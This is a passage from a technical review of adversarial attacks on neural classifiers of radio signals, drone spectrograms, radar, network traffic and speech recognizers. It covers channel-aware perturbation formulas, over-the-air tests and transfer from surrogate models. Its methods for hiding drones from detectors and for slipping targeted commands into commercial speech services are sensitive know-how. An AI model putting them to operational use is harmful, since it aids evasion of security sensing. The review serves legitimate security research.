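A phase error of 30 degrees leaves 87% of the perturbation's effect on the loss, and an error of 60 degrees leaves half. At 90 degrees the perturbation has no effect. At 180 degrees it lowers the loss by as much as it was meant to raise it, which reinforces the correct label. If every phase error is equally likely, the average effect is zero.

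A sender that perturbs its own signal mostly avoids this problem, because x and δ rotate together. Timing and frequency errors still weaken the attack, as Flowers and colleagues found in simulation. They computed each FGSM perturbation for one specific window of 128 samples. At an SPR of 12 dB, starting the window four samples late raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by 20%. Delays longer than eight samples, the length of one symbol, weakened the attack little further. A frequency offset of 0.1% raised accuracy on perturbed signals by about 10%, although the classifier had trained on offsets ten times as large.

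Noise also weakened some attacks. On one BPSK signal with an SPR of 10 dB, noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct label on average. A QPSK signal kept its wrong label under similar noise, so an eavesdropper could not rely on noise to undo an attack.

### Attacks that account for the channel

In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) gave the attacker a separate transmitter. They simulated a channel in which signals weaken with distance and fade at random, and attacked VT-CNN2, the classifier Sadeghi and Larsson had used, at an SNR of 10 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which ignores the channel, did little better than no attack when the perturbation was weak.

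Kim and colleagues then designed attacks for an adversary who knows the channel. In their model, each sample has its own channel factor, hⱼ. Let dⱼ be the perturbation the attacker wants the classifier to receive.

The most obvious remedy, channel inversion, sends dⱼ/hⱼ, scaled to fit the power limit. The perturbation arrives with the right shape, but the attacker uses most of the power on samples where the channel is weak.

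The "maximum received perturbation power" attack sends a multiple of hⱼ* · gⱼ instead, using the gradient for the true label to cause any error, or the negative gradient for a chosen wrong label to cause that one. Multiplying by hⱼ* cancels the rotation and puts more power where the channel is strong. This makes the first-order change in the loss as large as the power limit allows. It does not maximise received power, despite the attack's name, because that would require putting all the power into the sample where the channel is strongest.

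The third attack looks for the transmission that arrives closest to γdⱼ, a scaled copy of the desired perturbation, within the power limit. Its solution is

δⱼ = γ · hⱼ* · dⱼ / (|hⱼ|² + λ),

where the power limit determines λ and a search finds γ. With λ = 0 this is channel inversion. With a very large λ it becomes proportional to hⱼ* · dⱼ, so it lies between the other two.

Two samples are enough to show the differences. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1), the power limit is 2, and the channel is h = (−1, 0.1), which flips the sign of the first sample and cuts the second to a tenth.

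| Attack | Sent | Received | First-order change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | (1, 1) | (−1, 0.1) | −0.90 |
| Channel inversion | (−0.14, 1.41) | (0.14, 0.14) | 0.28 |
| Maximum received power | (−1.41, 0.14) | (1.41, 0.01) | 1.42 |

In the simulations, too, inversion did much worse than the maximum-power attack. The untargeted version of that attack was the strongest at most power levels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its ability to perturb the signal in any direction, while a targeted attack on 11 classes is limited to directions toward the ten wrong labels.

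### What the attacker has to know

All three channel-aware attacks require the attacker to know the classifier's parameters, the exact signal about to arrive and the exact channel. The longer paper, *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), also proposes a smoothing defence and explicitly assumes that the perturbation δ arrives synchronised with the sender's signal. Both papers then remove the knowledge requirements one by one.

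An attacker who knows only the channel's statistics can draw many random channels, compute a perturbation for each, and use principal component analysis to find the perturbations' common direction. Sadeghi and Larsson used the same method across signals instead of channels. Kim and colleagues also applied it to 40 signals collected in advance, which gave a universal perturbation.

| Attack | Classifier | Incoming signal | Channel |
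|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion, closest match, maximum power | Known | Known | Known exactly |
| Common direction over random channels | Known | Known | Statistics only |
| Universal, from 40 signals | Known | Unknown | Known exactly |
| Universal, over random channels | Known | Unknown | Statistics only |
| Universal, computed on a surrogate | Unknown | Unknown | Statistics only |

The universal perturbation built with the exact channel outperformed the attacks that used only channel statistics, even the one computed for the exact incoming signal. Kim and colleagues conclude that knowing the channel helps an attacker more than knowing the signal. At high power, this universal perturbation also outperformed channel inversion, which uses both the channel and the signal.

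Using a surrogate with the target's architecture but different training data weakened the attack only slightly. When the surrogate had one extra layer, however, the attack at high power was only about as effective as the one that ignored the channel. Such an attacker faces mismatches in both the model and the channel, and may face a third if the surrogate's training signals came through another channel.

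A perturbation designed for the channel to one receiver had no effect on a second receiver. To fool both with one transmission, Kim and colleagues corrected each receiver's gradient for its channel and pointed the perturbation along the weighted sum of the two gradients. This worked better than designing two perturbations separately and adding them. However, the attacker must know both channels and fool both receivers with the same transmit power.

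### Several antennas

Adding transmitters does not always strengthen an attack. In *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), several attackers at different places shared a fixed total power and reduced the classifier's accuracy no more than one attacker did. Each had chosen its own wrong label, so their perturbations did not all push the classifier toward the same error.

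A single attacker with several antennas can coordinate them. Kim and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the power between two antennas:

- Sending everything from the one antenna that does most harm was slightly better than having only one antenna.
- Giving more power to the antenna with the better channel made little difference when the antennas aimed at independently chosen labels.
- Giving more power to the antenna with the worse channel, again with independent labels, did worse than a single antenna.
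- Switching to the antenna with the stronger channel at every sample was much more effective than any of the others.

The second result is surprising, since favouring the better channel is close to the solution given by the first-order formula. In the published algorithm, the antennas' amplitude weights add up to 1, so two equally good antennas would each send at most a quarter of the permitted power, leaving at least half of it unused. This may partly explain the weak result.

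Kim and colleagues found that when the attacker switched antennas sample by sample, each added antenna lowered the classifier's accuracy further, though by less when the perturbation was already strong. Switching helps only if the channels change within a 128-sample recording. Otherwise, the method can do no better than choosing the most harmful antenna at the start. Channels between stationary radios often change much more slowly, so the simulation may overstate the gain.

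### Perturbations that need no synchronisation

An attacker who cannot measure the channel or match the sender's timing can look for a perturbation that works on average. The problem is to maximise

average over x, s, φ, Hₐ and n of L(f(Hₜx + e^(iφ) · Hₐ · Sₛδ + n), y)

within a power limit, where Sₛ delays the perturbation by s samples and f is the classifier. In principle, the optimiser draws a signal, delay, phase and channel at random, computes the gradient for that combination and adjusts δ slightly, then repeats with a new draw. Qin and colleagues' speech attack used the same idea with simulated rooms.

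According to the cosine formula, this should fail, because the first-order effect averages to zero over random phases. Any gain has to come from effects that the linear approximation leaves out, such as energy. Rotating a perturbation, or delaying one that repeats, changes the phase of each frequency component but not its magnitude.

If a signal has magnitude 0.1 at some frequency and the perturbation has magnitude 0.3, their sum has a magnitude between 0.2 and 0.4, at least double the original, whatever their relative phase. Where the signal has magnitude 1, the same perturbation could produce anything from 0.7 to 1.3. An unsynchronised attacker, who cannot control the relative phase, can therefore reliably add energy where the signal is weak but cannot reliably remove it where the signal is strong. Effects that do not depend on phase scale with the square of a small perturbation's amplitude,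 so they shrink faster than the linear effect as the perturbation gets weaker, and an unsynchronised attacker should expect to need more power than a synchronised one.

Results for radar fit this account. *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022) reports that random delays completely neutralised small perturbations computed for individual inputs and made larger ones, with a noise budget of 0.05, 36% less effective. By contrast, Sadeghi and Larsson's universal perturbation had lost almost none of its effectiveness when they shifted it at random, although their simulation left out phase rotation.

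Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, included the missing rotation. They argue that matching the sender's phase at the receiver would probably require close coordination with the radios under attack. They therefore trained a network to produce universal perturbations and rotated each by a random angle during training:

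I′ = I cos φ − Q sin φ and Q′ = Q cos φ + I sin φ.

The perturbations still lowered a modulation classifier's accuracy in simulation, but Bahramali and colleagues did not transmit them.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) used real radios in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*. They compared PGD, one universal perturbation for all signals, and one universal perturbation per modulation scheme. The per-scheme perturbations were more effective than the single universal one, and at low power they also beat PGD. They found that randomly rotating the training signals while computing the universal perturbations was crucial for making them work over a real channel.

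The tests covered distances of roughly 1 to 5 metres. At the shortest distance, the classifier's accuracy was 5.4% lower than in simulation on clean signals and 3.7% lower on perturbed ones, so transmission did not restore the accuracy lost to the attack. Over the whole range, the received signal weakened by 11.8 dB, but accuracy on both kinds of signal changed by less than 1%. When a separate, unsynchronised device sent the perturbation, the attack was only moderately less effective.

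The test was easier for the attacker because the radios shared a clock, which removed the frequency offset, and were close enough for a strong signal. In a separate simulation, Sandler and colleagues added increasing noise after the perturbation. Both kinds of universal perturbation eventually had no effect, while PGD still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. The universal perturbations were also poor at producing the attacker's chosen label, and pushed most signals towards a few classes.

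Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems*, also designed an attack to account for missing synchronisation and channel effects. Their study included systems that use radio for sensing as well as communication.

### Drone detectors that read spectrograms

Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, attacked detectors that convert I/Q samples into a spectrogram and process it as an image. Each detector draws boxes around the transmissions it finds and gives every box a confidence score for each type of drone. The attacker wants to hide one type of drone while the detector still reports the others, because a detector that suddenly finds nothing would arouse suspicion.

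Gazit and colleagues optimised the waveform rather than the spectrogram, computing gradients back through the spectrogram calculation. Like the audio attacks that changed waveforms directly, this method avoided spectrograms that no signal can produce. They shifted the perturbation by a random amount at every training step so that it would work at any delay.

Their objective has two parts. The first applies to the boxes that match a real transmission from the target drone. If sᵢ is the detector's confidence that box i contains this drone, the attacker minimises the average of

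−log(1 − sᵢ).

The first part is 2.3 when the confidence is 0.9 and 0.1 when the confidence is 0.1. The second part is the average change, up or down, in the scores for all other drones. The attacker multiplies the second part by 2 and adds it to the first, which penalizes the attack for disturbing other detections.

#### Results in software

Gazit and colleagues ran their main tests on recordings of one drone, a Mavic 2 Zoom, at an SPR of 10 dB. The detectors were four versions of YOLO and one Faster R-CNN, both widely used designs for finding objects in images. They measured average precision, which is 1 for a detector that finds every transmission without false alarms.

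| Perturbation | Target drone, range over five detectors | Other drones, range over five detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Random noise | 0.90 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Computed on the target detector | 0 to 0.08 | 0.81 to 0.96 |
| Computed on a surrogate of the same design | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Computed jointly on surrogates of all five designs | 0.23 to 0.54 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
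| Computed on surrogates of the other four designs | 0.33 to 0.64 | 0.94 to 0.98 |

When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the attack hid the drone almost completely. Against a detector design the attacker had never used, it reduced precision by about a third to two thirds. Gazit and colleagues describe this second case as the weakest form of the attack, but for two of the five detectors it worked better than a perturbation computed on a surrogate of the same design. Training on several designs seems to have compensated for leaving out the target's design.

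The joint perturbations for three other drones gave uneven results. Precision for the Mavic Air fell to 0.04 on one detector but stayed at 0.80 on another. Precision for the Mavic Pro was still 0.90 and 0.92 on two detectors, so the attack probably had almost no effect in those cases.

#### Results over the air

For the physical test, Gazit and colleagues transmitted the joint perturbation for the Mavic 2 Zoom without recomputing it. They measured the share of the drone's signals that each detector missed.

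| Distance | Missed without attack | Missed under attack | Other drones missed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 0.4% to 3.9% | 71.5% to 100% | 2.9% to 6.9% |
| 5 metres | 0.2% to 5.2% | 90.7% to 100% | 3.7% to 16.0% |
| 7 metres | 1.3% to 9.6% | 87.5% to 100% | 3.3% to 18.3% |

Most of the YOLO detectors missed at least 99% of the target's signals at every distance. The exception was YOLOv9, which missed 71.5% at 3 metres. Faster R-CNN missed 87.5% to 90.7%.

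These rates are not comparable with the software results for the same perturbation, although they look better for the attacker. The physical test ignored every box with a confidence below 0.4, so a drone detected with a confidence of 0.3 counted as missed. Average precision, the measure used for the software results, gives some credit for such a detection. The physical results therefore do not imply that transmission strengthened the attack.

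They also do not cover a detector of unfamiliar design, because the joint perturbation came from surrogates of all five designs. Gazit and colleagues did not report a physical test with random noise of the same power. Noise had almost no effect in software, so it is an unlikely explanation for the missed drones, but transmitting it as a control would have ruled it out.

Gazit and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. They worked in an office, with idle drones at three fixed distances from 3 to 7 metres, and the target stayed on a predetermined channel. They also adjusted the transmitted power so that the perturbation arrived at the level used in software. They therefore tested how changes in the radio path affected the attack, but not whether an attacker could judge the right power unaided.

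### Barrier or constraint

The evidence that the channel is a real barrier comes mostly from attacks computed for one exact input. A delay of four samples noticeably weakened Flowers and colleagues' perturbations. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, Sadeghi and Larsson's attack almost stopped working when it was not corrected for the channel. An attacker who knows the channel can make the attack effective again, but the channel may be hard to learn. If the receiver also transmits, the attacker can often estimate the channel from those transmissions. This is not possible with an eavesdropper that only listens, and its channel changes whenever either antenna moves by a few centimetres.

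The other reading is that the channel is only one more constraint on the optimiser. Tests by Sandler and colleagues and by Gazit and colleagues support this, since their fixed perturbations worked without a measured channel or matched timing. Distance alone may not protect the classifier either. A perturbation transmitted from beside the sender weakens about as quickly as the signal, so the SPR changes little until noise masks the perturbation.

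The two readings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different attacks. A separate transmitter is unlikely to deliver the weakest perturbations that succeed in software, because these depend on an exact phase at every sample. Stronger universal perturbations can survive transmission, and Gazit and colleagues' result at an SPR of 10 dB is direct evidence of this. A perturbation of that strength gives a defender a much larger signal to detect than the faint changes that fool a classifier in software.

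Movement could still determine whether an attack succeeds, because it changes the path while the perturbation is arriving and shifts the perturbation's frequency. Neither physical experiment included a moving transmitter. Sandler and colleagues had also removed the ordinary frequency offset between radios. Gazit and colleagues used a separate transmitter, which presumably had an offset, but they did not measure its effect.

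## Whether attacks transfer to other models and receivers, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who has no copy of the target classifier may have to rely on transfer from a surrogate. This often works on images, but results on signals range from almost complete transfer to no successes in more than 250,000 attempts.

### Building a surrogate

An attacker can train a surrogate model without any contact with the target. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who does this by collecting data of the same kind as the target's training data. In its experiment with handwritten eights and nines, the target and surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each.

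An attacker who can query the target can use its outputs as labels to train a substitute network, as Karim and colleagues did with their student network. In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) attacked a convolutional and a recurrent modulation classifier this way. They trained a fully connected network on the labels the target returned, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on that network, and sent the target the examples that fooled it.

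Usama and colleagues used a tenth of the test signals from RML2016.10a, the public dataset that Sadeghi and Larsson had used for their attack. The performance of both targets fell by 60%, although neither had the surrogate's architecture. Usama and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbations or compare them with random noise, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the perturbations' direction and how much from their power.

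### The transfer rate

The simplest measure of transfer is the share of inputs on which the target goes wrong. That figure mixes two things, how well the attack worked on the surrogate and how much of its effect carried over. Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Network Perturbations*, separate them. They keep only the inputs that both models classify correctly before the attack and compute

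transfer rate = (number that the target misclassifies under attack) / (number that the surrogate misclassifies under attack).

Suppose both models classify 1,000 signals correctly, and the perturbations then fool the surrogate on 800 of them and the target on 400. The transfer rate is 50%, and the attack fools the target on 40% of the signals. A weak attack can also have a high transfer rate. If it fools the surrogate on ten signals and the target on nine, the rate is 90%, but the target still classifies 991 of the 1,000 correctly.

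The transfer rate also depends on the attacker's goal. If a perturbation meant to produce "open the door" yields gibberish on the target model, it counts as a success in an untargeted test but a failure in a targeted one.

### Why the gradients have to agree

Demontis and colleagues derive how much a transferred perturbation can do from the same linear approximation that underlies FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss, both taken at the original input. An attacker with an L2 limit of ε sends ε · ĝ/‖ĝ‖₂, the best perturbation for the surrogate. The target's loss then rises by about

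ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access to the target, the attacker would have obtained ε · ‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that survives, just as the cosine of the phase error was for a perturbation sent through a single-path radio channel.

The earlier linear classifier, here with 1,000 weights of 0.1 or −0.1, illustrates how an attack loses effect when it transfers. An attacker who knows the weights can change each input by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, adding 0.001 each time and 1 in total. If the attacker has only a surrogate, whose weights have the same size but match the target's signs in 60% of places, then 600 changes raise the score and 400 lower it. The net rise is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. This is 20% of the white-box effect, but still more than random noise of the same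 power would typically achieve.

If 20% of an attack's effect survives the change of model, the attacker would have to make the perturbation five times as large in amplitude to restore the full effect. That takes 25 times the power and lowers the signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) by 14 dB. At 50% agreement between the models, the perturbation has no effect, and below 50% it strengthens the correct answer. Over a radio channel, phase error weakens the attack further. An independent phase error of 60 degrees would halve the remaining 20%, leaving about 10% of the original effect.

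The formula also includes ‖g‖₂, the size of the target's own gradient, which does not depend on the surrogate. In the tests on digits, targets with stronger regularization, a training penalty that keeps a model's function smooth, had smaller gradients and resisted attack better than less regularized models of the same kind. The surrogate's flexibility also affects transfer, through ĝ. A very flexible surrogate can have a loss full of bumps that depend on its particular training examples, and an attack that climbs one of these bumps may not raise the target's loss. Smoother surrogates therefore tended to produce perturbations that transferred better.

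For the same reason, perturbations of minimum size are less likely to transfer. An attack that stops just past the surrogate's decision boundary may fail on a target whose boundary is slightly different. Demontis and colleagues recommend using the whole permitted perturbation to make the surrogate as confidently wrong as possible.

*Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a reason why separately trained networks have gradients that agree. If a faint, fragile pattern in the data helps to predict the label, any network trained on those data may come to rely on it, whatever its architecture. A small perturbation that reverses the pattern then fools every network that relies on it. For radio signals, such a pattern could be a weak trace that a transmitter's filter leaves at the edge of the band. On this account, transfer should depend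 more on the models' training data than on their architectures.

### Attacks that crossed between models

In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) tried to transfer attacks between music genre classifiers with very different inputs. The surrogate took spectrograms, and the target took waveforms of 110,250 samples. They ran FGSM and BIM on the surrogate, combined each altered spectrogram with the original recording's phase, and converted the result back to audio.

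Conversion alone did not reduce the waveform network's accuracy, which was 78.29% on the unattacked rebuilt recordings and 77.99% on the originals. Accuracy fell to 27.91% with FGSM and 33.35% with BIM.

The order was reversed on the spectrogram network, where BIM cut accuracy to 9.89% and FGSM cut it to 16.76%. The BIM perturbations seem to have been fitted too closely to the surrogate, but they were also quieter. The signal-to-noise ratio of the altered audio averaged about 20 dB for BIM and 15 dB for FGSM, so the FGSM perturbations had more than three times as much power. Four listeners noticed a difference in every pair, mostly slight background noise. Any audible noise might reduce a genre classifier's accuracy somewhat, but Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise of equal power.

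In Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' tests on 85 time-series datasets, a second network lost 88% as much accuracy as the surrogate under FGSM and 75% as much under BIM. The corresponding figures for Koerich and colleagues' music networks are similar, at 86% and 68%. Both attacks had the same L-infinity limit in the time-series tests, which makes it more likely that BIM's extra steps partly fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate.

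Nasr and colleagues attacked classifiers of network traffic. An observer who cannot read encrypted traffic can still record each packet's timing, direction and size, and neural networks can often recognize a website from that record. The "attacker" here may be someone protecting a user's privacy. Because nobody can predict a live connection's packets, Nasr and colleagues computed universal perturbations.

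They tested two pairs of models. In the first, they inserted extra packets to disrupt website recognition, using one convolutional network as the surrogate for another with a different structure. In the second, they delayed packets to disrupt DeepCorr, a network that matches the two ends of an anonymous connection, with AlexNet, an image network, as the surrogate.

| Change to the traffic | Transfer rate |
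|---|---|
| 100 inserted packets | 31% |
| 500 inserted packets | 86% |
| 1,000 inserted packets | 97% |
| Delays averaging 0 ms, with a spread of 20 ms | 47% |
| Delays averaging 20 ms, with the same spread | 76% |
| Delays averaging 50 ms, with the same spread | 89% |

The transfer rates rise steeply with the strength of the perturbation, but so does the added traffic, which reaches 25% with 1,000 extra packets. For weak perturbations, the transfer rate also overstates the attack's effect on the target. With 100 extra packets, the surrogate's accuracy fell from 92% to 28%, so it lost about 70% of the connections it had recognized. A transfer rate of 31% therefore implies that the target lost only about a fifth. In both pairs, the surrogate and target were trained on the same data, whereas an outsider would have to collect data independently.

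Ma, Zhang and colleagues' attack on LoRa fingerprints provides better-controlled evidence of transfer. They computed a universal perturbation using different devices and a different type of network from the target's, and it still did far more damage than noise of the same power.

Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on LoRa Device Identification and Rogue Signal Detection*, tested whether a perturbation can also transfer from one task to another. Their receiver runs two networks on the same 32 I/Q samples. One identifies which of two devices is transmitting, and the other classifies the transmission as genuine or an imitation. The genuine signals came from outdoor recordings, and the imitations were generated statistically. FGSM perturbations worked well against the network they were computed for. They were less effective against the other network, and their effectiveness fell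 sharply when the target was the imitation detector but less when it was the device classifier. Gaussian noise had little effect on either network. The imbalance fits the first-order formula, in which the cosine is the same in both directions but the size of the target's gradient differs.

### The dispute over speech recognition

The starkest failures to transfer were in speech recognition. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, the network that Carlini and Wagner had attacked, on the same recordings with the same settings, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They picked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter them so that they would be transcribed as phrases such as "open the door" and "take a picture".

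This produced 17,243 adversarial examples that worked on the copy they were made for. None produced the chosen phrase on any other copy, even among the ten most likely transcriptions. Another 239,968 examples, made with PGD and chosen for high confidence, also all failed on other copies. Transfer also failed completely between copies with the same seed, which still differed because graphics processors do not add numbers in a fixed order.

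Abdullah and colleagues then made the task as easy as they could by targeting the recognizer's second most likely transcription instead of a command. For "Mary had a little lamb", for example, the target was "Mary belittled a lamb". With these targets, 6.5% of the faint examples and 40% of the louder, higher-confidence ones transferred. For the third most likely transcription, the figures were 3% and 31%.

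These tests required the target to output the attacker's exact phrase, which is much harder than producing a chosen class label because every character must be correct. If each of the 13 characters in "open the door" independently had an 80% chance of transferring correctly to another model, the whole phrase would transfer only about 5% of the time (0.8¹³). The experiments do not show how often the examples merely garbled the transcription.

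A second difficulty appears in image research, where *S⁴ST* (2024) reports that an ordinary targeted attack soon makes the surrogate almost certain of the chosen label. The surrogate's gradient then shrinks, and what remains quickly stops aligning with the gradients of other models.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the conclusion that targeted speech attacks do not transfer. They argued that the failed examples contained only weak traces of the target phrase. Starting from Carlini and Wagner's method, they added random noise during the optimisation, so that the perturbation had to survive it, and confined the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 hertz. They hid ten everyday phrases in two-second clips of songs, using DeepSpeech 0.1.0 as the surrogate. Five of the phrases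 reached Microsoft's commercial speech service, about whose model they knew nothing:

| Phrase | Examples that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also on 0.2.0 | Also on 0.3.0 | Also on Microsoft's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my car | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| How is the weather | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 |
| Open the front door | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Open the website | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Turn off the light | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

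The counts overstate the attack's success. Chen and colleagues saved a new example after every ten steps of a single optimisation, so the 141 examples for "where is my car" all come from one attack, and the fair score is five phrases out of ten. They also counted a success if the phrase appeared anywhere among the five likeliest transcriptions from Microsoft or the ten likeliest from DeepSpeech. This lenient criterion doesn't explain the disagreement with Abdullah and colleagues, who had also checked the top ten and found nothing.

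Loudness probably matters more. The signal-to-noise ratios lay between about 4 and 12 dB, so the perturbation had between 6% and 41% of the power of the music. At that level it may contain some of the actual sound of the phrase. Chen and colleagues' analysis gives some support for this. In two-second clips, the recognizer timed the letters of "weather" much as it did for a synthetic voice speaking the word. In four-second clips, the timing was less natural and the results were worse. If the perturbation does sound a little like the command, it could transfer because other recognizers pick up that sound, rather than because it exploits a quirk of DeepSpeech. The oddest results in the table are two phrases that reached Microsoft's service but no other version of DeepSpeech. This explanation would account for them only if Microsoft's recognizer was better at picking faint words out of music,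 which nobody tested.

#### The effect of pretraining

Findings on transfer changed again with speech recognizers trained in two stages. Self-supervised pretraining teaches a network general patterns from recordings without transcripts, and fine-tuning then trains it on transcribed speech. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) compared ordinary recognizers with several versions of Wav2Vec2, a network pretrained this way.

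They measured targeted attacks by the word error rate between the target model's output and the attacker's sentence. A rate of 0% means the two match exactly. The rate can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.

| Surrogate | Target | Word error rate against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Recurrent network | 96% |
| Recurrent network | Transformer | 108% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours of transcribed speech | Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | 48% |
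| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 61% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 63% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 large | 91% |

Targeted attacks failed to transfer between the ordinary recognizers, as Abdullah and colleagues had also found. Attacks between the two smaller Wav2Vec2 models transferred about half of the attacker's sentence. These two models start from the same pretrained network, so a surrogate and its target share much of their training. The large model does not share those starting weights, yet attacks computed on it partly worked on a smaller one. Olivier and Raj think this suggests that the pretraining method itself contributes to transfer.

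They also attacked the public pretrained network before any fine-tuning. Without a target transcript, they searched for a perturbation that moves the network's internal representation of a recording as far as possible. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, this raised the two fine-tuned models' error rates against the true transcript from 6% and 4% on clean speech to 82% and 96%. The large model's rate rose only to 10%. An attacker who knows which public network a company started from may therefore not need the company's data or access to its product.

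### Surrogates trained behind another radio channel

A radio attacker's surrogate model has to learn from signals that the attacker receives, which travel by a different path from those that reach the target. A speech attacker with a copy of the training files does not have this problem.

*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulates a surrogate-based attack on a radio that shares a band with another user. The radio uses a network to classify 16 I/Q samples as "signal" or "noise", and transmits only if the result is "noise". The attacker wants the network to misclassify the other user's signal as "noise" so that the radio transmits over it. To train a surrogate, the attacker records the other user's signal from its own position and infers the labels from when the radio transmits, because it does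 so only after its network has classified the samples as "noise".

Kim and colleagues kept the attacker at a fixed distance from the target and moved it away from the other user, from half the target's distance from that user to one and a half times that distance. The attacker's best success rate fell as it moved away. They conclude that surrogates trained on differently distributed signals severely limit the attack.

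Their own results complicate this. At one position, the attacker was as far from the other user as the target was, so the two networks learned from signals with the same distribution. An attacker at half that distance did better, even though the distributions differed. A stronger, less noisy signal seems to have helped more than a matching one. The harm may therefore come more from training a surrogate on poor recordings than from the mismatch.

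Two further findings fit the theory of Demontis and colleagues. First, using the surrogate to calculate the smallest sufficient power worked less well than transmitting at full power, as one would expect if the surrogate's and the target's decision boundaries differ. More power did not always help, though, because a signal that is too strong no longer resembles noise. Second, replacing the surrogate with a deeper network changed almost nothing. In the group's experiments on modulation classifiers, by contrast, one extra layer had badly weakened the attack at high power. Those classifiers had to separate 11 schemes rather than two classes, so the outputs of two networks could differ in more ways.

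In most of these tests, the attacker knew the exact signal arriving at the target and the attacker's channel to the target. Success dropped further when the attacker instead used the signal received at its own antenna.

### Momentum, input variation and ensembles

Researchers have three main ways to keep an attack from overfitting to one surrogate model. In all three, they look for a perturbation direction that would also fool other models.

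Momentum carries part of each gradient over to the next step. With μ for the share carried over, the attacker computes

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁ and xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)),

where Π again projects the result back within the limit. Components of the gradient that keep their sign from step to step build up, while those that flip back and forth cancel. The flipping components are more likely to come from small bumps in the surrogate's loss.

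Input variation randomly changes the input before each gradient computation. For images and spectrograms, this usually means resizing the array and padding its edges. The perturbation then has to work on many slightly different versions of the input.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, combined the two methods, together with a filter that smooths each gradient. They attacked networks that sort spectrograms of simulated radar pulses into three types. Five networks served as surrogates and four smaller ones as targets, which gives 20 pairs. Averaged over these pairs, the targets' error rates were as follows:

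| Attack | Mean error rate on the targets |
|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 21% |
| PGD | 35% |
| FGSM | 42% |
| Momentum, input variation and smoothing | 63% |

The order below the last row matches the theory's prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for minimal changes, fooled every surrogate completely but transferred worst. FGSM, the crudest attack, transferred better than PGD.

Results for some model pairs differed widely from the averages. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate and DenseNet as the target, the combined method raised the error rate from PGD's 9% to 67%. With VGG11 as the surrogate and MobileNet as the target, it lowered the rate from 65% to 39%.

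Twelve of the combined method's 20 scores lie within one percentage point of 66.67%. If the three pulse types were equally common, a classifier that gave every input the same label would have that error rate. Many targets may therefore have given nearly every input the same label, which any strong enough disturbance might cause. The FGSM results make this more plausible. With one surrogate, FGSM caused errors on only 5% of that surrogate's own inputs, but on 57% and 66% of the inputs to two targets it had never been fitted to. Ma and colleagues did not test random noise, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from a better shared direction.

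The benefit of input variation also depends on the surrogate. On images, *The Scissors Effect* (2026) finds that random resizing helps attacks computed on ordinary surrogates but often harms those computed on adversarially trained ones, for which it is sometimes best to use no variation. An attacker who switches to a more robust surrogate may therefore have to turn off input variation, which most attack toolkits enable by default.

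An ensemble attack adds up the gradients of several surrogates. In the linear example, suppose that each surrogate matches the target's signs in 60% of places and that the surrogates make their mistakes independently. The majority sign of three surrogates is then correct in 65% of places, which keeps 30% of the white-box effect, compared with 20% for one surrogate. Five surrogates keep 37%. If all the surrogates make the same mistakes, extra ones add nothing. Variety therefore matters more than number, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) recommends deriving varied surrogates from a few base networks to limit the training required. Gazit and colleagues' drone attack applies the ensemble method to signals, and its perturbations, computed on four detector designs, also weakened a fifth design.

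Sagduyu and Erpek used the same sum for a different purpose. They knew both of the LoRa receiver's networks and wanted one transmission to fool the two together, so they computed

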